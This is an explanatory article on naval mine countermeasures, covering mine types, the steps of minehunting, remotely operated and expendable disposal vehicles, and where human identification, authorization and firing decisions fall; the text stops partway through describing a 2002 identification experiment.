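# Human authorization in the destruction of sea mines by remotely operated and expendable vehicles

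## Sea mines and the steps of minehunting

A sea mine is an explosive charge in a watertight case that stays in the water until a ship sets it off. Navies lay mines to close a harbour or a strait, or to make an enemy spend weeks reopening one. Mine countermeasures forces search for mines with sonar, send a diver or a small remotely operated vehicle to inspect anything that resembles one, and blow up the mines they confirm. When they use a vehicle, a person normally watches its camera feed and decides whether the vehicle may destroy the object.

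The economics of mine warfare favour the side that lays the mines. Kady, Hoch, Davidson and colleagues (2016), in *Efficacy Evaluation of Current and Future Naval Mine Warfare Neutralization Method*, a project report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, note that some mines cost less than $2,000, and they cite a NATO estimate that clearing a minefield can take up to 200 times as long as laying it. In the Second World War, American aircraft laid more than 12,000 mines in Japanese shipping routes and harbour approaches and sank roughly 650 ships, according to *Naval Mine Warfare*, a history from the US Naval History and Heritage Command.

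Mines can disrupt shipping even when their presence is only suspected. In June 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the International Maritime Organization estimated that about 80 mines lay in the main shipping lanes of the Strait of Hormuz. Yet according to Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines*, maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes by early September, and the one confirmed sighting came from a Pakistani survey vessel. The price of war-risk insurance, which also reflects the threat from missiles and drones, had meanwhile risen to as much as ten times its prewar level. A clearance force therefore has to destroy mines and also establish which objects on the seabed are not mines.

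### Where mines sit and what sets them off

The U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare* (1996), a manual for battle group and squadron commanders, sorts mines first by their position in the water. A bottom mine is heavier than water and lies on the seabed, where mud or sand may bury it. Its case doesn't need to float, so it can hold a large charge. But the blast has to reach the ship, so the manual rates bottom mines most effective against surface ships in water less than 200 feet (61 metres) deep. A moored mine floats at a set depth on a cable or chain attached to an anchor. It suits deeper water than a bottom mine but carries less explosive. A drifting mine has no anchor and moves with the wind and current. This endangers neutral and friendly ships too, so designers usually fit a device that sinks the mine after a short time.

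These differences affect how crews find and destroy a mine. A bottom mine is easy to confuse with a rock or an oil drum. A moored mine hangs in mid-water, so a vehicle has to bring its charge up to the case or cut the cable. A drifting mine will have moved from where sonar last recorded it. Massimo Vianello and Giovanni Giorguli write in The Maritime Executive's *Hormuz and the Era of Assymetry* that Iran's stock includes moored and bottom mines as well as Chinese-made self-propelled ones. A self-propelled mine travels under its own power to its planned position and then behaves as an ordinary bottom mine.

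The other distinction concerns firing. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. In one common design the hull breaks a fragile vial inside a projecting horn, fluid from the vial activates a battery, and the battery fires the charge. An influence mine needs no touch. Its sensors pick up the changes a passing ship makes in its surroundings: a disturbance in the earth's magnetic field, engine and propeller noise, or the drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull. Many mines require two or three of these signals together. A ship counter can let several vessels pass before the mine fires on the next, and a delay timer can keep the mine inactive for as long as a year. (Some mines instead take their firing signal through a cable from a control station on shore.)

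### Sweeping and hunting

Minesweeping attacks all the mines in a strip of water at once, without anyone examining them individually. In mechanical sweeping, the sweeper tows a wire with cutters that sever mooring cables. The freed mines rise to the surface, usually still live, and someone then has to destroy them. In influence sweeping, the sweeper tows a magnetic cable or a noisemaker that imitates a ship, so that mines explode at a safe distance.

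Mine designers can do a good deal to defeat sweeping. A mine set to detonate only after six ships have passed will not detonate during the first six passes of a sweep. The sweep's signal must also suit the mine's settings, which the sweeping force may not know. In 1996 the U.S. Navy manual listed no sweep against pressure sensors. Instead, it suggested sending a "guinea pig" ship, reinforced with flotation material, to set off the mines and absorb the damage.

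The manual calls minehunting "a one-on-one operation". The hunter looks for the mine itself, so ship counters, arming delays and sensor settings do not affect whether sonar can find it. Hunting is harder when mines are buried, lie on a cluttered seabed or have casings that return a weak echo. The manual's general rule is to hunt where conditions permit and sweep where they do not, partly because a hunting ship can detect a mine before coming within range of the mine's sensors, while a sweeping ship often has to pass over the mine first. Kady and colleagues add that sweeping gives less confidence that a field is clear.

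Only hunting raises the question of who approved the destruction of a particular object. In a sweep nobody singles one out.

### One contact through six steps

The U.S. Navy manual divides minehunting into detection, classification, localization, identification and neutralization, and Kady and colleagues use the same five headings twenty years later. Both also describe reacquisition, or finding the object again, but don't list it as a separate step. It should be one, because the unit that finds an object is often not the unit that destroys it. American crews called it "blow as you go" when one ship found a mine and dealt with it before moving on, and "bumper pool" when a ship or helicopter mapped a whole area and left the objects to another unit, which started from their charted positions.

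Suppose a ship's crew is searching a channel 130 feet (40 metres) deep and will log one object as contact 27.

**Detection.** The sonar sends out pulses of sound and displays the echoes. At this point, the only evidence of a mine is an echo that stands out from the surrounding seabed. An operator watches the screen, often with help from software. The AN/SQQ-32, a sonar on American minehunting ships, already had computer-aided detection for cluttered areas in 1996. Contact 27 begins as a bright spot a few hundred yards ahead. The operator can mark it with little risk, because a false alarm only leads to a second look, while a missed echo may leave a mine in the channel.

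**Classification.** The operator now examines the contact with a higher-resolution sonar to judge whether its size, shape and echo are mine-like. The ship may move to view it from another side. Under the manual, a contact that the operator cannot confidently rule out stays on the list as mine-like until identification proves otherwise. Contact 27 appears as a cylinder about six feet long, half sunk in sand. It could be a bottom mine or a length of pipe, so the operator classifies it as mine-like.

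This caution slows minehunting on a littered seabed. In Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*, Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's mine warfare centre in Ostend, says that classifying contacts properly takes longer as the number of detections grows. A vehicle or diver also makes an unnecessary trip to each harmless object that classification fails to rule out.

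**Localization.** The ship fixes the contact's position as precisely as it can. This step is mostly measurement, which the satellite receiver and plotting system handle with little human judgment. The manual specifies latitude and longitude to a thousandth of a minute, which is about six feet (1.85 metres) on the north-south axis. The real error can be larger, because the satellite receiver gives only the ship's position and the sonar must measure the range and bearing from the ship to the object. The entry for contact 27 also records which navigation sensor and map datum the ship used, so that another crew can repeat the fix.

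**Reacquisition.** The next morning a second ship arrives and lowers a disposal vehicle. The vehicle travels to the recorded position, under a pilot's control or along a programmed route, and searches with its own short-range sonar. Near contact 27 it finds two echoes thirty yards apart. The pilot has to decide which of them the first ship recorded, or inspect both.

Estimates of the time this takes vary widely. The manual gives an average of 30 to 45 minutes per contact for the AN/SLQ-48, a vehicle that a minehunting ship guides down its sonar beam. Kady and colleagues, relying on a 2009 Navy publication, say that reacquiring and identifying a single contact can take several hours, depending on the accuracy of the recorded position, bottom roughness, sediment, clutter and depth.

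**Identification.** This step relies on sight instead of sound. The manual calls for an optical system, which in practice means a video camera or a diver's eyes. According to the manual, positive identification keeps the force from using charges on harmless objects and from assuming that a minefield exists where there is none. A person normally makes this judgment. On the screen, contact 27 is covered in weed, but the operator can make out lifting lugs and a bolted cover plate, and concludes that it is a mine of a known type. If it had been a pipe, the crew would have recorded it as harmless, and a later survey could ignore the same echo in the same place.

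**Neutralization.** An explosive charge can make a mine harmless by setting off the mine's own explosive, which the manual calls countermining, or by wrecking the firing mechanism or flooding the case. Countermining leaves nothing behind to confuse a sonar. The second method takes a smaller charge but leaves an object that may still look like a mine. A person gives the command to fire. At contact 27, the charge explodes without setting off the mine's main explosive. Neither the water's surface nor the sonar display can show for certain whether the mine is harmless, so the manual calls for a diver or vehicle to inspect it, at once if time allows and otherwise after the urgent work is over. The inspection finds a split and flooded case.

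### Why vehicles took over from divers

Divers used to do the last two steps by hand, and some still do. A small boat takes the diver to the recorded position, where the diver searches by eye or with a hand-held sonar, examines the object and places a charge. The U.S. Navy manual sets the working limit at 200 feet, or 300 feet with emergency breathing equipment. A vehicle can make the same trip repeatedly all day, but the manual states that nitrogen building up in the body prevents a diver from going to that depth continually.

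The stronger reason is the danger to divers. A diver beside an influence mine is handling explosives at sea, and the mine's trigger may behave unpredictably. Kady and colleagues say the mine warfare community is shifting towards uncrewed systems for this reason. They also say that vehicles are generally faster than divers, which may be true, but they did not test this because their simulation did not include divers.

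Early vehicles still left some work to divers. The AN/SLQ-48 could cut a moored mine's cable, but the mine then drifted and divers had to blow it up. In June 2026 the Royal Navy deployed a new underwater mine disposal system aboard the support ship RFA Lyme Bay for a planned multinational clearance of Hormuz, according to *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026). Divers still do some of this work, however. By September, American special forces had spent four months clearing mines there with divers and uncrewed craft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*, which cites a Financial Times report. Stephen N R, drawing on the same report, describes sonar craft finding a suspected mine, after which either a diver places a charge or a robotic craft destroys it.

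### Identifying, authorizing and firing

Accounts of minehunting often go straight from recognizing a mine to blowing it up. The manual's five steps do not include permission. Kady and colleagues similarly describe the Archerfish, a one-shot vehicle that carries its own warhead, by saying that the operator determines whether the target is a mine and the weapon then detonates it. This process involves three separate acts. Identification is the factual judgment that the object is a mine, authorization is the decision that the force may destroy it, and firing is the command that sets off the charge. These acts are easy to treat as one because one person may perform all three within a minute.

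Identifying a mine, authorizing its destruction and firing the charge are separate steps. If an identified mine rests against a gas pipeline, an explosion might break the pipe, and the U.S. Navy manual provides for moving such a mine elsewhere first. If the mine is of an unknown type, the right order might be to leave it intact, because the manual ranks recovering several mines to learn their settings among the commander's highest priorities, unless intelligence has already supplied those settings. A commander short of time could also permit the destruction of a mine-like contact that nobody has identified, at the risk of using a charge on a rock. Even a properly authorized shot may have to wait because a diver is in the water nearby.

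The distinction also matters for automation, since a machine could take over one of the acts and leave the others to people. For example, software might identify the mine while an officer authorizes its destruction. A system is commonly said to have a **human in the loop** if it cannot fire until a person approves that particular engagement, and a **human on the loop** if it will fire by itself unless a supervising person stops it.

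The difference between having a human in the loop and a human on the loop is clearest when the operator does not respond. For example, a vehicle may be holding its charge against a contact while the operator is busy with an alarm elsewhere on the ship. With a human in the loop, the vehicle needs approval to fire, so the mine stays where it is, but with a human on the loop, the vehicle destroys the mine unless the operator stops it. A broken communications link has the same two results, because the operator can neither approve the detonation nor stop it.

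Neither phrase measures the quality of the decision, since an operator who approves every target two seconds after the picture appears is still "in the loop".

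## Vehicles that carry a camera and an explosive charge to the mine

Disposal vehicles come in two main designs. A charge-laying vehicle leaves its charge at the mine and withdraws before the charge explodes. An expendable neutralizer carries the charge inside its body and blows up with the mine. The design determines how late an operator can call off the shot and what is lost by doing so, though manufacturers mostly compare the two on cost, weight and speed.

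### The PAP 104

France built the first of these vehicles to be widely used. The French mine warfare centre, GESMA, wanted a device that could work up to 500 metres from its ship, in water 10 to 100 metres deep, for up to 20 minutes, according to Military Periscope's *PAP 104 Series ROV mine-neutralization vehicle*. It also had to be silent and almost entirely non-magnetic to avoid setting off influence mines.

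The initials in PAP 104 stand for *poisson auto-propulsé*, or self-propelled fish. Exail, the French company that now makes the vehicle, describes it in *Mine Identification and Disposal Systems* as the first wire-guided underwater robot for identifying and destroying mines.

The crew lowers the vehicle into the water with a charge slung beneath it. A coaxial cable unwinds from a bobbin as the vehicle travels, and a television camera in the nose sends pictures to a console on the ship. If the operator sees a bottom mine, the vehicle drops its charge there, and the crew fires it once the vehicle has moved clear.

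For a moored mine, the crew replaces the charge with an explosive cutter. *Mine Warfare and Diving* (1992), a UK Ministry of Defence magazine for Royal Navy specialists, describes how it works. The cutter sits in the camera's field of view. On a command from the console, a small gun ejects it and a spring-loaded arm closes around the mooring cable. A timer gives the PAP time to withdraw safely before the cutter explodes and severs the cable. Ejecting the cutter is the operator's last command, so the operator must make the decision before the vehicle withdraws. The delay protects the vehicle, but it would give the operator time to reconsider only if the explosion needed a further command.

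The PAP is reusable, but each run uses up the cable and a ballast weight called a dragrope. In the same magazine, a naval operations officer calculated the cost for HMS Middleton, a British minehunter, over two exercises in the Mediterranean. The ship made 37 runs. Four identified mines, 22 found other objects, from parachute housings to large rocks, and the crew aborted the other 11. At £880 for a cable bobbin and about £187 for a dragrope, the runs cost £39,470, or nearly £10,000 for each mine. The officer expected Britain's Hunt-class ships to make at least 5,000 runs over the next five years, leaving 125 tonnes of lead and 5,000 kilometres of cable on the seabed. For peacetime inspections, he proposed buying an ordinary camera vehicle, which would pay for itself after about 100 runs.

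*The PAP Mark 5 Optical Fibre Link* (Duranton and Vigne, 1989) reported that the PAP had been in service since 1972 and that 11 navies were operating it from 76 ships, with more than 300 vehicles in all. The French Navy received its own in 1977, according to Shephard Media's *ECA to supply consumables for PAP demining ROVs*, so the 1972 date may refer to an earlier batch. British crews used the PAP in live operations in the Falklands and the Persian Gulf. Later versions could go deeper and manoeuvre vertically. According to Army Recognition, the Mark 6 still carries either a standard NATO disposal charge or a cutter. The French Navy planned to keep its PAPs until the mid-2020s.

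### The AN/SLQ-48 and the Double Eagle

The U.S. Navy's charge-laying vehicle, the AN/SLQ-48, is much larger, at 2,700 pounds (about 1,225 kilograms). Engineers in San Diego began work on it in the mid-1970s, and it entered service in 1987, according to the Naval Undersea Museum's *Mine Neutralization Vehicles* (2016). It draws its power from the ship through an umbilical 1,067 metres long. Most such vehicles run on batteries, according to Military Periscope's *AN/SLQ-48 Mine Neutralization System*. Power from the ship lets the vehicle stay at the object without draining a battery, but the ship needs a winch to manage a kilometre of cable under constant tension.

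After the ship guides the vehicle towards the contact, the vehicle searches with its own sonar and uses a low-light television camera for the final approach. The crew can fit it with one of several explosive packages. *AN/SLQ-48*, a 1999 page from the Federation of American Scientists, lists one package that places a charge near a bottom mine and another that cuts the cable of a moored mine. In November 1996, the Navy's test command recommended fleet use of a third package, which destroys a moored mine in place.

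Once the explosive is in position, the vehicle returns to the ship, and the crew detonates the charge by sending a coded sound signal through the water. Without that signal, the charge should stay where it is, unexploded. The crew can still decide not to detonate it while the vehicle returns and is hoisted aboard. At its top speed of six knots, the vehicle takes nearly six minutes to travel the full length of its umbilical.

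According to the same page, the vehicle is underpowered and poorly suited to shallow water, and it may leave behind an object that still looks like a mine on sonar, along with a charge that an impact could set off later. The U.S. Navy received 57 of the vehicles, used them in the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, and is now phasing them out.

Saab's Double Eagle works the same way but is smaller. The Royal Australian Navy's *Double Eagle Mk. II* describes a version that is 2.2 metres long, dives to 500 metres and reaches six knots. An optical fibre in its 1,000-metre tether carries commands to the vehicle and returns sonar and camera images to a console in the ship's operations room. The vehicle carries a disposal charge underneath, or a cutter for the wire or chain of a moored mine. Australia fitted each of its Huon-class minehunters with two Double Eagles.

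### The argument for using up the whole vehicle

In *Submersible mine neutralisation vehicle*, a patent that the British company GEC-Marconi first filed in 1995, Adams argued against using vehicles that lay a charge and return to the ship. Such a vehicle is too expensive to lose, and so bulky that a ship has room for only a few and could quickly run out. It is also slow, because it has to retreat a long way before the charge is fired, in case the mine explodes too, and then return to the ship for the next charge. Adams argued that a vehicle built for a one-way trip could be much smaller and cheaper, since it needs no mechanism for releasing a charge and no range for the return journey.

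BAE Systems, which now holds the patent, sells a one-shot vehicle, so this is a manufacturer's argument for such vehicles. The point about bulk is easy to check, though. An American minehunter carries two SLQ-48s. Shephard Media's *Atlas Elektronik modernizes German minehunters of Class 332* describes a plan to give each German ship six reusable SeaFox vehicles and racks for 24 expendable ones. Each SeaFox weighs 43 kilograms, so all 30 weigh about as much as one SLQ-48.

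A force with many vehicles can also attack several mines at once. In the simulations for *Efficacy Evaluation of Current and Future Naval Mine Warfare Neutralization Method*, Kady and colleagues found that performance improved significantly when neutralizers worked in parallel or were deployed from aircraft.

The argument about cost is weaker, because it depends on what the vehicles find. HMS Middleton's crew identified 26 objects, and only four were mines. If the crew had needed a live, single-use vehicle to inspect each object, they would have used 22 warheads on rocks and rubbish. Manufacturers therefore also sell a recoverable version of the vehicle without a warhead.

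### SeaFox

SeaFox, from the German company Atlas Elektronik, is an expendable neutralizer 1.31 metres long and 39 centimetres across. Atlas Elektronik's *Mine Identification and Disposal System SeaFox* gives its speed as more than five knots. Naval Technology lists a maximum speed of six knots, a depth limit of 300 metres and an endurance of up to 100 minutes, depending on the task. Four reversible motors drive it, and an extra thruster lets it hover.

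An optical fibre carries signals between the vehicle and its console, and an onboard battery supplies the power. A homing sonar finds the object that the ship recorded earlier, which the manufacturer says takes minutes. The console can steer the vehicle automatically, or the operator can steer it manually. A camera then shows the object to the operator. The warhead is a shaped charge, which concentrates its blast in one direction, so the operator has to point the vehicle at the mine as well as bring it close.

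The SeaFox C, for combat, carries a warhead. Atlas Elektronik also sells the SeaFox I, for identification, which has the same body but carries a ballast weight in place of the warhead. Its battery is rechargeable, unlike the C version's. A third version, the SeaFox T, is for training.

American crews have used the inspection vehicle both before and after a shot. *SeaFox Makes Minehunting a Breeze* (MarineLink, 2013) describes crews using it to identify possible mines that the ship's sonar has picked up. *Technology Aids Mine Hunting During IMCMEX* (Willis, 2016) describes an April 2016 exercise in the Middle East in which the crew of USS Sentry sent a live SeaFox C against an inert training mine. Matthew Drees, the sailor who piloted it, then took an inspection vehicle back and saw that the charge had crushed the mine's sensor chamber, which would have made a live mine harmless. Drees had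 been in the Navy for three years and had never heard of anyone using a live round.

### Archerfish, Minesniper and K-Ster

The other expendable neutralizers have similar designs. Archerfish, from BAE Systems, has two propulsors that run in a fast mode for the journey and a hover mode for the inspection. The U.S. Navy launches it from MH-60S helicopters, and BAE Systems' *Archerfish Mine Disposal System* (2025) lists ships, small boats and uncrewed craft as other possible launch platforms. According to a U.S. Navy fact file, the vehicle can travel automatically to the edge of the search area, and an operator then steers it manually to find the mine.

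The Norwegian company Kongsberg makes the Minesniper. The company's page *Minesniper Mk III* lists a sonar, a video camera, a battery and a fibre bobbin, and Kongsberg says a crew can have the vehicle ready to launch in 15 minutes. The console records the operator's screen and voice, so investigators could later check what the operator saw and said before firing.

Exail makes the K-Ster C as well as the PAP. The K-Ster C's most distinctive part is a head that tilts up or down by as much as 90 degrees. The head holds the shaped charge, so the operator can aim at a mine on the seabed while the body stays level in the current. Exail's *K-Ster C* describes automatic transit and hovering, with safety interlocks that remain in place until the final firing. Naval Technology gives a weight of 50 kilograms and a range of 2,000 metres, while a more recent Army Recognition article gives 55 kilograms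 and 1,500 metres. Exail now makes the vehicle in quantity, and in July 2026 it announced an agreement with the arms manufacturer KNDS for several hundred more warheads (Exail 2026).

These vehicles differ most in whether a crew can recover a live one that has not been fired. Willis quotes Drees as saying that, on an American ship in 2016, a SeaFox C could not be recovered after launch, and that if it malfunctioned the crew had to send another one to blow it up. An undated Naval Technology report on the 2,000th SeaFox, bound for the German Navy, says that a new fuze and control unit allow a crew to bring an unused SeaFox C safely back on board. Both accounts can be right, since vehicles from older batches would not have the new fuze. Seapower's *BAE Systems Secures Major Mine Neutralizer Contract with U.S. Navy* describes a plan for Archerfish, in which new fuzing "will allow it to be recovered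 and reused". BAE's 2025 datasheet lists only the inert version as reusable.

| Live vehicle | Published limits | Version without a warhead | Can a crew recover an unused live one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaFox C | 300 m depth, 100 minutes | SeaFox I for inspection, SeaFox T for training | Yes with the newer fuze, according to Naval Technology; no on USS Sentry in 2016, according to Willis |
| Archerfish | None in BAE's datasheet | Inert version for training and inspection | Planned, according to Seapower |
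| Minesniper Mk III | None on Kongsberg's page | Training and inspection version | Unclear: Kongsberg sells a recovery basket but does not link it to the live version |
| K-Ster C | 300 m depth, 60 minutes | K-Ster I for inspection, K-Ster CT for training | Exail makes no such claim |

Of these vehicles, only SeaFox has a published statement that crews can already recover a live one, and that statement applies only to SeaFox vehicles with the newer fuze.

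### Time to reconsider, and the cost of saying no

Suppose the vehicle at contact 27 is an SLQ-48. It has placed its charge and is returning to the ship when a fishing boat strays towards the site. The officer in charge can wait, since the charge won't explode until the ship sends the signal. Meanwhile, the crew could also replay the video or ask a specialist on another ship about the object. If the specialist recognizes it as a piece of oilfield equipment, the officer can cancel the detonation.

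Once the vehicle has placed the charge and left with its camera, the crew can study the recorded pictures before firing, but they cannot get a new view without sending the vehicle back. If they cancel the shot, a live charge remains beside the object, and someone will have to recover or destroy it.

With a SeaFox C at contact 27, the camera is still pointing at the object when the operator gives the command to fire, so the operator would see a diver who swam into view. Firing destroys the vehicle and ends the inspection. The crew can wait only as long as the battery lasts, which is at most 100 minutes from launch, including the journey out. An expendable neutralizer therefore gives the crew a more current picture than a charge-laying vehicle does, but less time to think.

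If the crew can't recover a live vehicle, they lose it even if they refuse to fire, whether the object is a mine or a rock. Refusing also leaves an unexploded warhead in the channel as a new hazard. The operator therefore has a reason to fire even when the picture is doubtful.

According to BAE's datasheet for Archerfish, crews normally destroy even objects they have identified as harmless, so that these don't remain on the seabed as mine-like contacts. If contact 27 turned out to be a length of pipe, the crew would therefore blow it up anyway, unless they had a particular reason to avoid an explosion there. Identification would then affect the crew's records more than what they did to the object, and the important decision would be the earlier one to launch a live vehicle.

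If the operator sends an inspection vehicle first and the object turns out to be a rock, the crew can recover the vehicle and use it again. Marine Technology News describes a K-Ster system that works this way from an uncrewed boat. Crew members on shore pilot the inspection vehicle by radio or satellite, and they launch the armed one only if they have found a mine. The drawback is that the armed vehicle then has to make a separate trip and find the mine again. A recoverable armed vehicle avoids the second trip, since the operator can inspect the object and then either fire or bring the vehicle back, but the crew must accept the risk of hoisting a live warhead on board.

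### Attaching the charge and firing from a distance

Some newer systems, including the one the Royal Navy put aboard RFA Lyme Bay in June 2026, have gone back to leaving a charge at the mine. The Lyme Bay system consists of a small reusable vehicle called Defender, an attachment called Viper and a firing system called Tornado. The ship carries two sets. Singsit (2026), in *RFA Lyme Bay arrives in Middle East for Hormuz mine clearance mission*, reported the ship's arrival in the region on 24 June.

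According to the Royal Navy, an operator with a rugged laptop, in a small boat or in a compartment on the ship, steers Defender to the mine or lets it follow pre-set coordinates. Defender sends back video and sonar images throughout. When the vehicle is in position, Viper drives a nail into the mine to attach a shaped charge. Defender then backs away, unrolling a firing cable as it goes. Once it is at a safe distance, the operator calls out a warning and fires the charge. The crew then hauls Defender in and prepares it for the next mine.

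The nail keeps the charge attached to the mine, so the system does not need a cutter like the PAP's for moored mines. The Royal Navy considers the system particularly suitable for buoyant mines just below the surface and says that Ukrainian forces have already used it. British divers had only a few weeks of training on it before the ship sailed. One of them, Charlie Rich, said that they could still get into the water themselves if it failed.

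As with the SLQ-48, the operator can delay detonation while the vehicle withdraws. But by then the vehicle has driven a nail into what may be a live mine, so the crew needs to be confident about what the object is, and have permission to disturb it, before attaching the charge.

Atlas Elektronik had offered something similar for SeaFox years earlier. Defaiya's *ATLAS ELEKTRONIK Enhances SeaFox Systems Capabilities* (2011) describes COBRA, a tool that clips onto the reusable vehicle and delivers a separate charge. It can attach the charge with nails, a harpoon or a magnetic grab, and the crew fires the charge by coded radio signal. France and Britain have chosen the same approach for their joint programme to replace the French PAPs. According to Janes, the programme's disposal vehicle, Saab's MuMNS, works from an uncrewed boat and can nail charges to up to three mines before it retreats.

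Carrying several charges saves the trips back to the ship that Adams complained about, but it also lengthens the time between looking and firing. Atlas advertised COBRA as able to set off charges on several targets remotely. If a crew waits to fire until three charges are in place, the picture of the first mine was taken before the vehicle reached the second.

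## Finding the object again and identifying it on camera

The operator of a disposal vehicle starts with a position on a chart and tries to identify the object there as "mine" or "not a mine". The operator has to bring the vehicle to the right place, find an object, confirm that it is the one the sonar recorded, and recognize it from a camera picture. A mistake at any of these steps can leave a mine in the channel.

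### From the helicopter to the mine

The U.S. Navy has published a fairly complete outline of this work for the helicopter-launched Archerfish. The opening steps appear in *Airborne Mine Neutralization System (AMNS)*, a 2004 report by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) office, which reports on how weapons perform in realistic tests. The crew enters the contact's reported position before take-off or on the way out, and the helicopter then hovers at a safe distance from that position.

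The crew lowers a launcher holding up to four vehicles into the water and releases them one at a time. According to the U.S. Navy's *AN/ASQ-235 Airborne Mine Neutralization System* (2025), the vehicle can travel automatically to the edge of the search area, where an operator at a console in the helicopter takes over and steers it by hand. Satellite navigation doesn't work under water, so an acoustic tracking system in the launcher determines the vehicle's position. The vehicle also monitors its depth and its distance from the bottom.

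The operator first looks for the object with sonar, which reaches much further than a camera. When a likely echo appears, the operator brings the vehicle in close, holds it there, and uses its light and video camera to see what the echo came from. The operator sets off the warhead only after positively identifying the object on video as a mine.

The recorded position is accurate enough to send a vehicle near the object, but somebody still has to choose among the sonar echoes there. Control changes from automatic to manual at about this point.

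The mine's recorded position may also be out of date. *Efficacy Evaluation of Current and Future Naval Mine Warfare Neutralization Method*, by Kady and colleagues, points out that the helicopter cannot carry both the Archerfish launcher and the laser it uses to find mines near the surface. The crew has to return to the ship to change equipment between finding a mine and attacking it. A moored mine will probably still be there, but a drifting one may not.

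### Checking that it is the right object

The pilot at contact 27 found two echoes thirty yards apart. Suppose one is a rock and the other is the mine, and the pilot inspects only the rock. The picture is excellent and the pilot correctly reports a rock, so the crew marks contact 27 as harmless while the mine remains thirty yards from the rock.

When American minehunting ships use SeaFox, the crew checks whether the inspection vehicle and the ship's sonar operator are looking at the same object. Marine Technology News reported in 2013 that the vehicle sends its sonar and camera data to a display in the ship's combat information center, the compartment where the crew monitors the sensors. The crew compares the data with the ship's own sonar sweep of the area. If the crew then identifies a mine by sight, it can prepare an armed SeaFox.

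The inspection and the comparison together can take 10 to 12 minutes, according to a Marine Technology News article that promotes the new system. That would be a large improvement on the older SLQ-48's average of 30 to 45 minutes. But the article gives the time in which a crew can do the job, which seems more likely to be a good time than an average one.

A helicopter crew has no ship's sonar covering the same spot. It has to rely on the launcher's tracking system and the vehicle's own sonar, so an error in the original position is harder to notice.

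Sometimes the operator finds nothing. This doesn't show that the contact was harmless, because a mine may have drifted, sand may have covered it, or the first crew may have recorded the wrong place. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting* (Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors, 2021) presents a method for estimating how many mines remain after a search. It assumes that crews find 95% of contacts again, and it allows a contact to be classed as a mine, a harmless object or unidentified. The third option matters because an operator who must answer yes or no will sometimes guess.

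### What the operator looks for

Most mines have a regular shape, unlike most objects on the seabed. The operator looks for a clean outline, such as a cylinder, a sphere or a cone with its top cut off, and then for fittings that a rock would not have, like lifting lugs, a bolted plate or the horns of a contact mine. With a moored mine, the cable running down from the case is a strong clue.

Size also helps identify an object, but a single camera doesn't measure it well because a small object close to the lens can look the same as a large one farther away. Nevis, Bryan and colleagues (2002), in *Object Detection Using a Background Anomaly Approach for Electro-Optic Identification Sensors*, call human operators unparalleled at detecting and recognizing objects of interest. They add that operators may have trouble telling a 68-inch object from a 72-inch one, and a difference that small can separate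 two types of mine. This limitation matters less if the crew only needs to know whether the object is a mine.

Kongsberg says that the Minesniper's camera display overlays data on the picture and guides the operator towards the target. *Mine* (2018), an image from the Norwegian minehunter Rauma in DVIDS, the US military's online picture library, shows the sort of data involved: the vehicle's heading, its depth (35.3 metres) and its height above the bottom (30 centimetres).

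### What spoils the picture

Another picture from the Rauma, in the same set, shows an object so covered in marine growth that its fittings are hidden and an operator would see only a rounded lump. NATO's caption identifies it as Second World War ordnance at the bottom of the Oslo Fjord, but the library describes it as possibly a mine, a buoy or part of a sunken vessel.

Cloudy water is a more general problem. Kady and colleagues set visibility in their simulation between zero and 20 feet (6 metres), which they describe as the full range in known hostile waters. When an operator can see only one foot, a six-foot cylinder never appears whole on the screen, and the operator has to piece it together from close-ups. Extra light may not help much, because suspended particles reflect it back into the lens. Darkness in clear water is easier to deal with, because Archerfish, SeaFox and Minesniper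 all carry lights.

Amy Phung, a doctoral researcher who works on underwater robots, told the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) that pilots in murky water sometimes have to stop and wait for it to clear. Waiting is easier for a scientific expedition than for a navy trying to reopen a strait. Sonar lets the pilot keep steering and avoiding obstacles, but WHOI notes that highly detailed sonar images take time to process.

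If the operator has time, a detailed sonar image can sometimes replace the camera. In ECO Magazine's *Sound Metrics Aids Identification and Classification of Unexploded Ordnance in North Sea*, a team working in zero visibility used an imaging sonar to match an object to a German LMB ground mine by its rounded nose, tail shape and measured size. Sound Metrics makes the sonar, and the article describes a success, so it doesn't show how often the method fails.

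Current makes it hard to hold the camera on the object. Kady and colleagues used currents of up to four knots, which would leave a SeaFox with a top speed of six knots only two knots to spare. During development, the helicopter-launched version of SeaFox missed its requirement for work in strong currents, according to DOT&E, and the short operational test that followed in April 2004 did not include such currents. DOT&E's *MH-60S* (2016) still listed a test of Archerfish in medium currents among the recommendations that the Navy had not carried out.

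Currents also move sediment, as the National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) notes, so a mine that was exposed when the sonar recorded it may be partly hidden from the camera by sand when the vehicle arrives. The Navy's requirement for the Archerfish system covers only moored mines and unburied bottom mines, and in 2016 the Navy still planned to use fleet exercises to find out how the system performs against buried ones.

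Finally, some mines look like ordinary objects even in a good picture. *Electro-Optic Identification Research Program*, by the US Navy researchers Taylor and Cordes, gives the example of a tire, a rock and a truncated cone, the shape of some bottom mines. The three have very similar contrast in an ordinary image but differ in height, so they are easier to tell apart in an image that records the distance to each point. One of the programme's two laser sensors could produce such an image, but an ordinary video camera cannot.

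### How often operators are right

The US Navy says SeaFox lets crews "identify mines with certainty" without sending in divers. Navies have published very little that would let anyone check this. There seems to be no published figure for how often operators confuse mines and rocks when watching live video from a disposal vehicle.

Secrecy explains some of the gap. Kady and colleagues included a probability of misidentification in their simulation, but they used broad ranges of values instead of the systems' actual capabilities, which they say would have required a classified setting. Their figures are therefore model inputs and can't be used to judge how good operators are.

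The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment that Taylor and Cordes ran at a Navy laboratory in Florida in July 2002. They placed computer models of 12 objects on a real picture of the seabed, each in nine orientations, then blurred the images by varying amounts to imitate the effects of water and equipment. The 13 observers, who were Navy personnel and civilian government employees, first learned to name at least 95% of the objects in sharp images. Each then viewed 216 blurred images and had to pick one of the 12 objects every time. Taylor and Cordes corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

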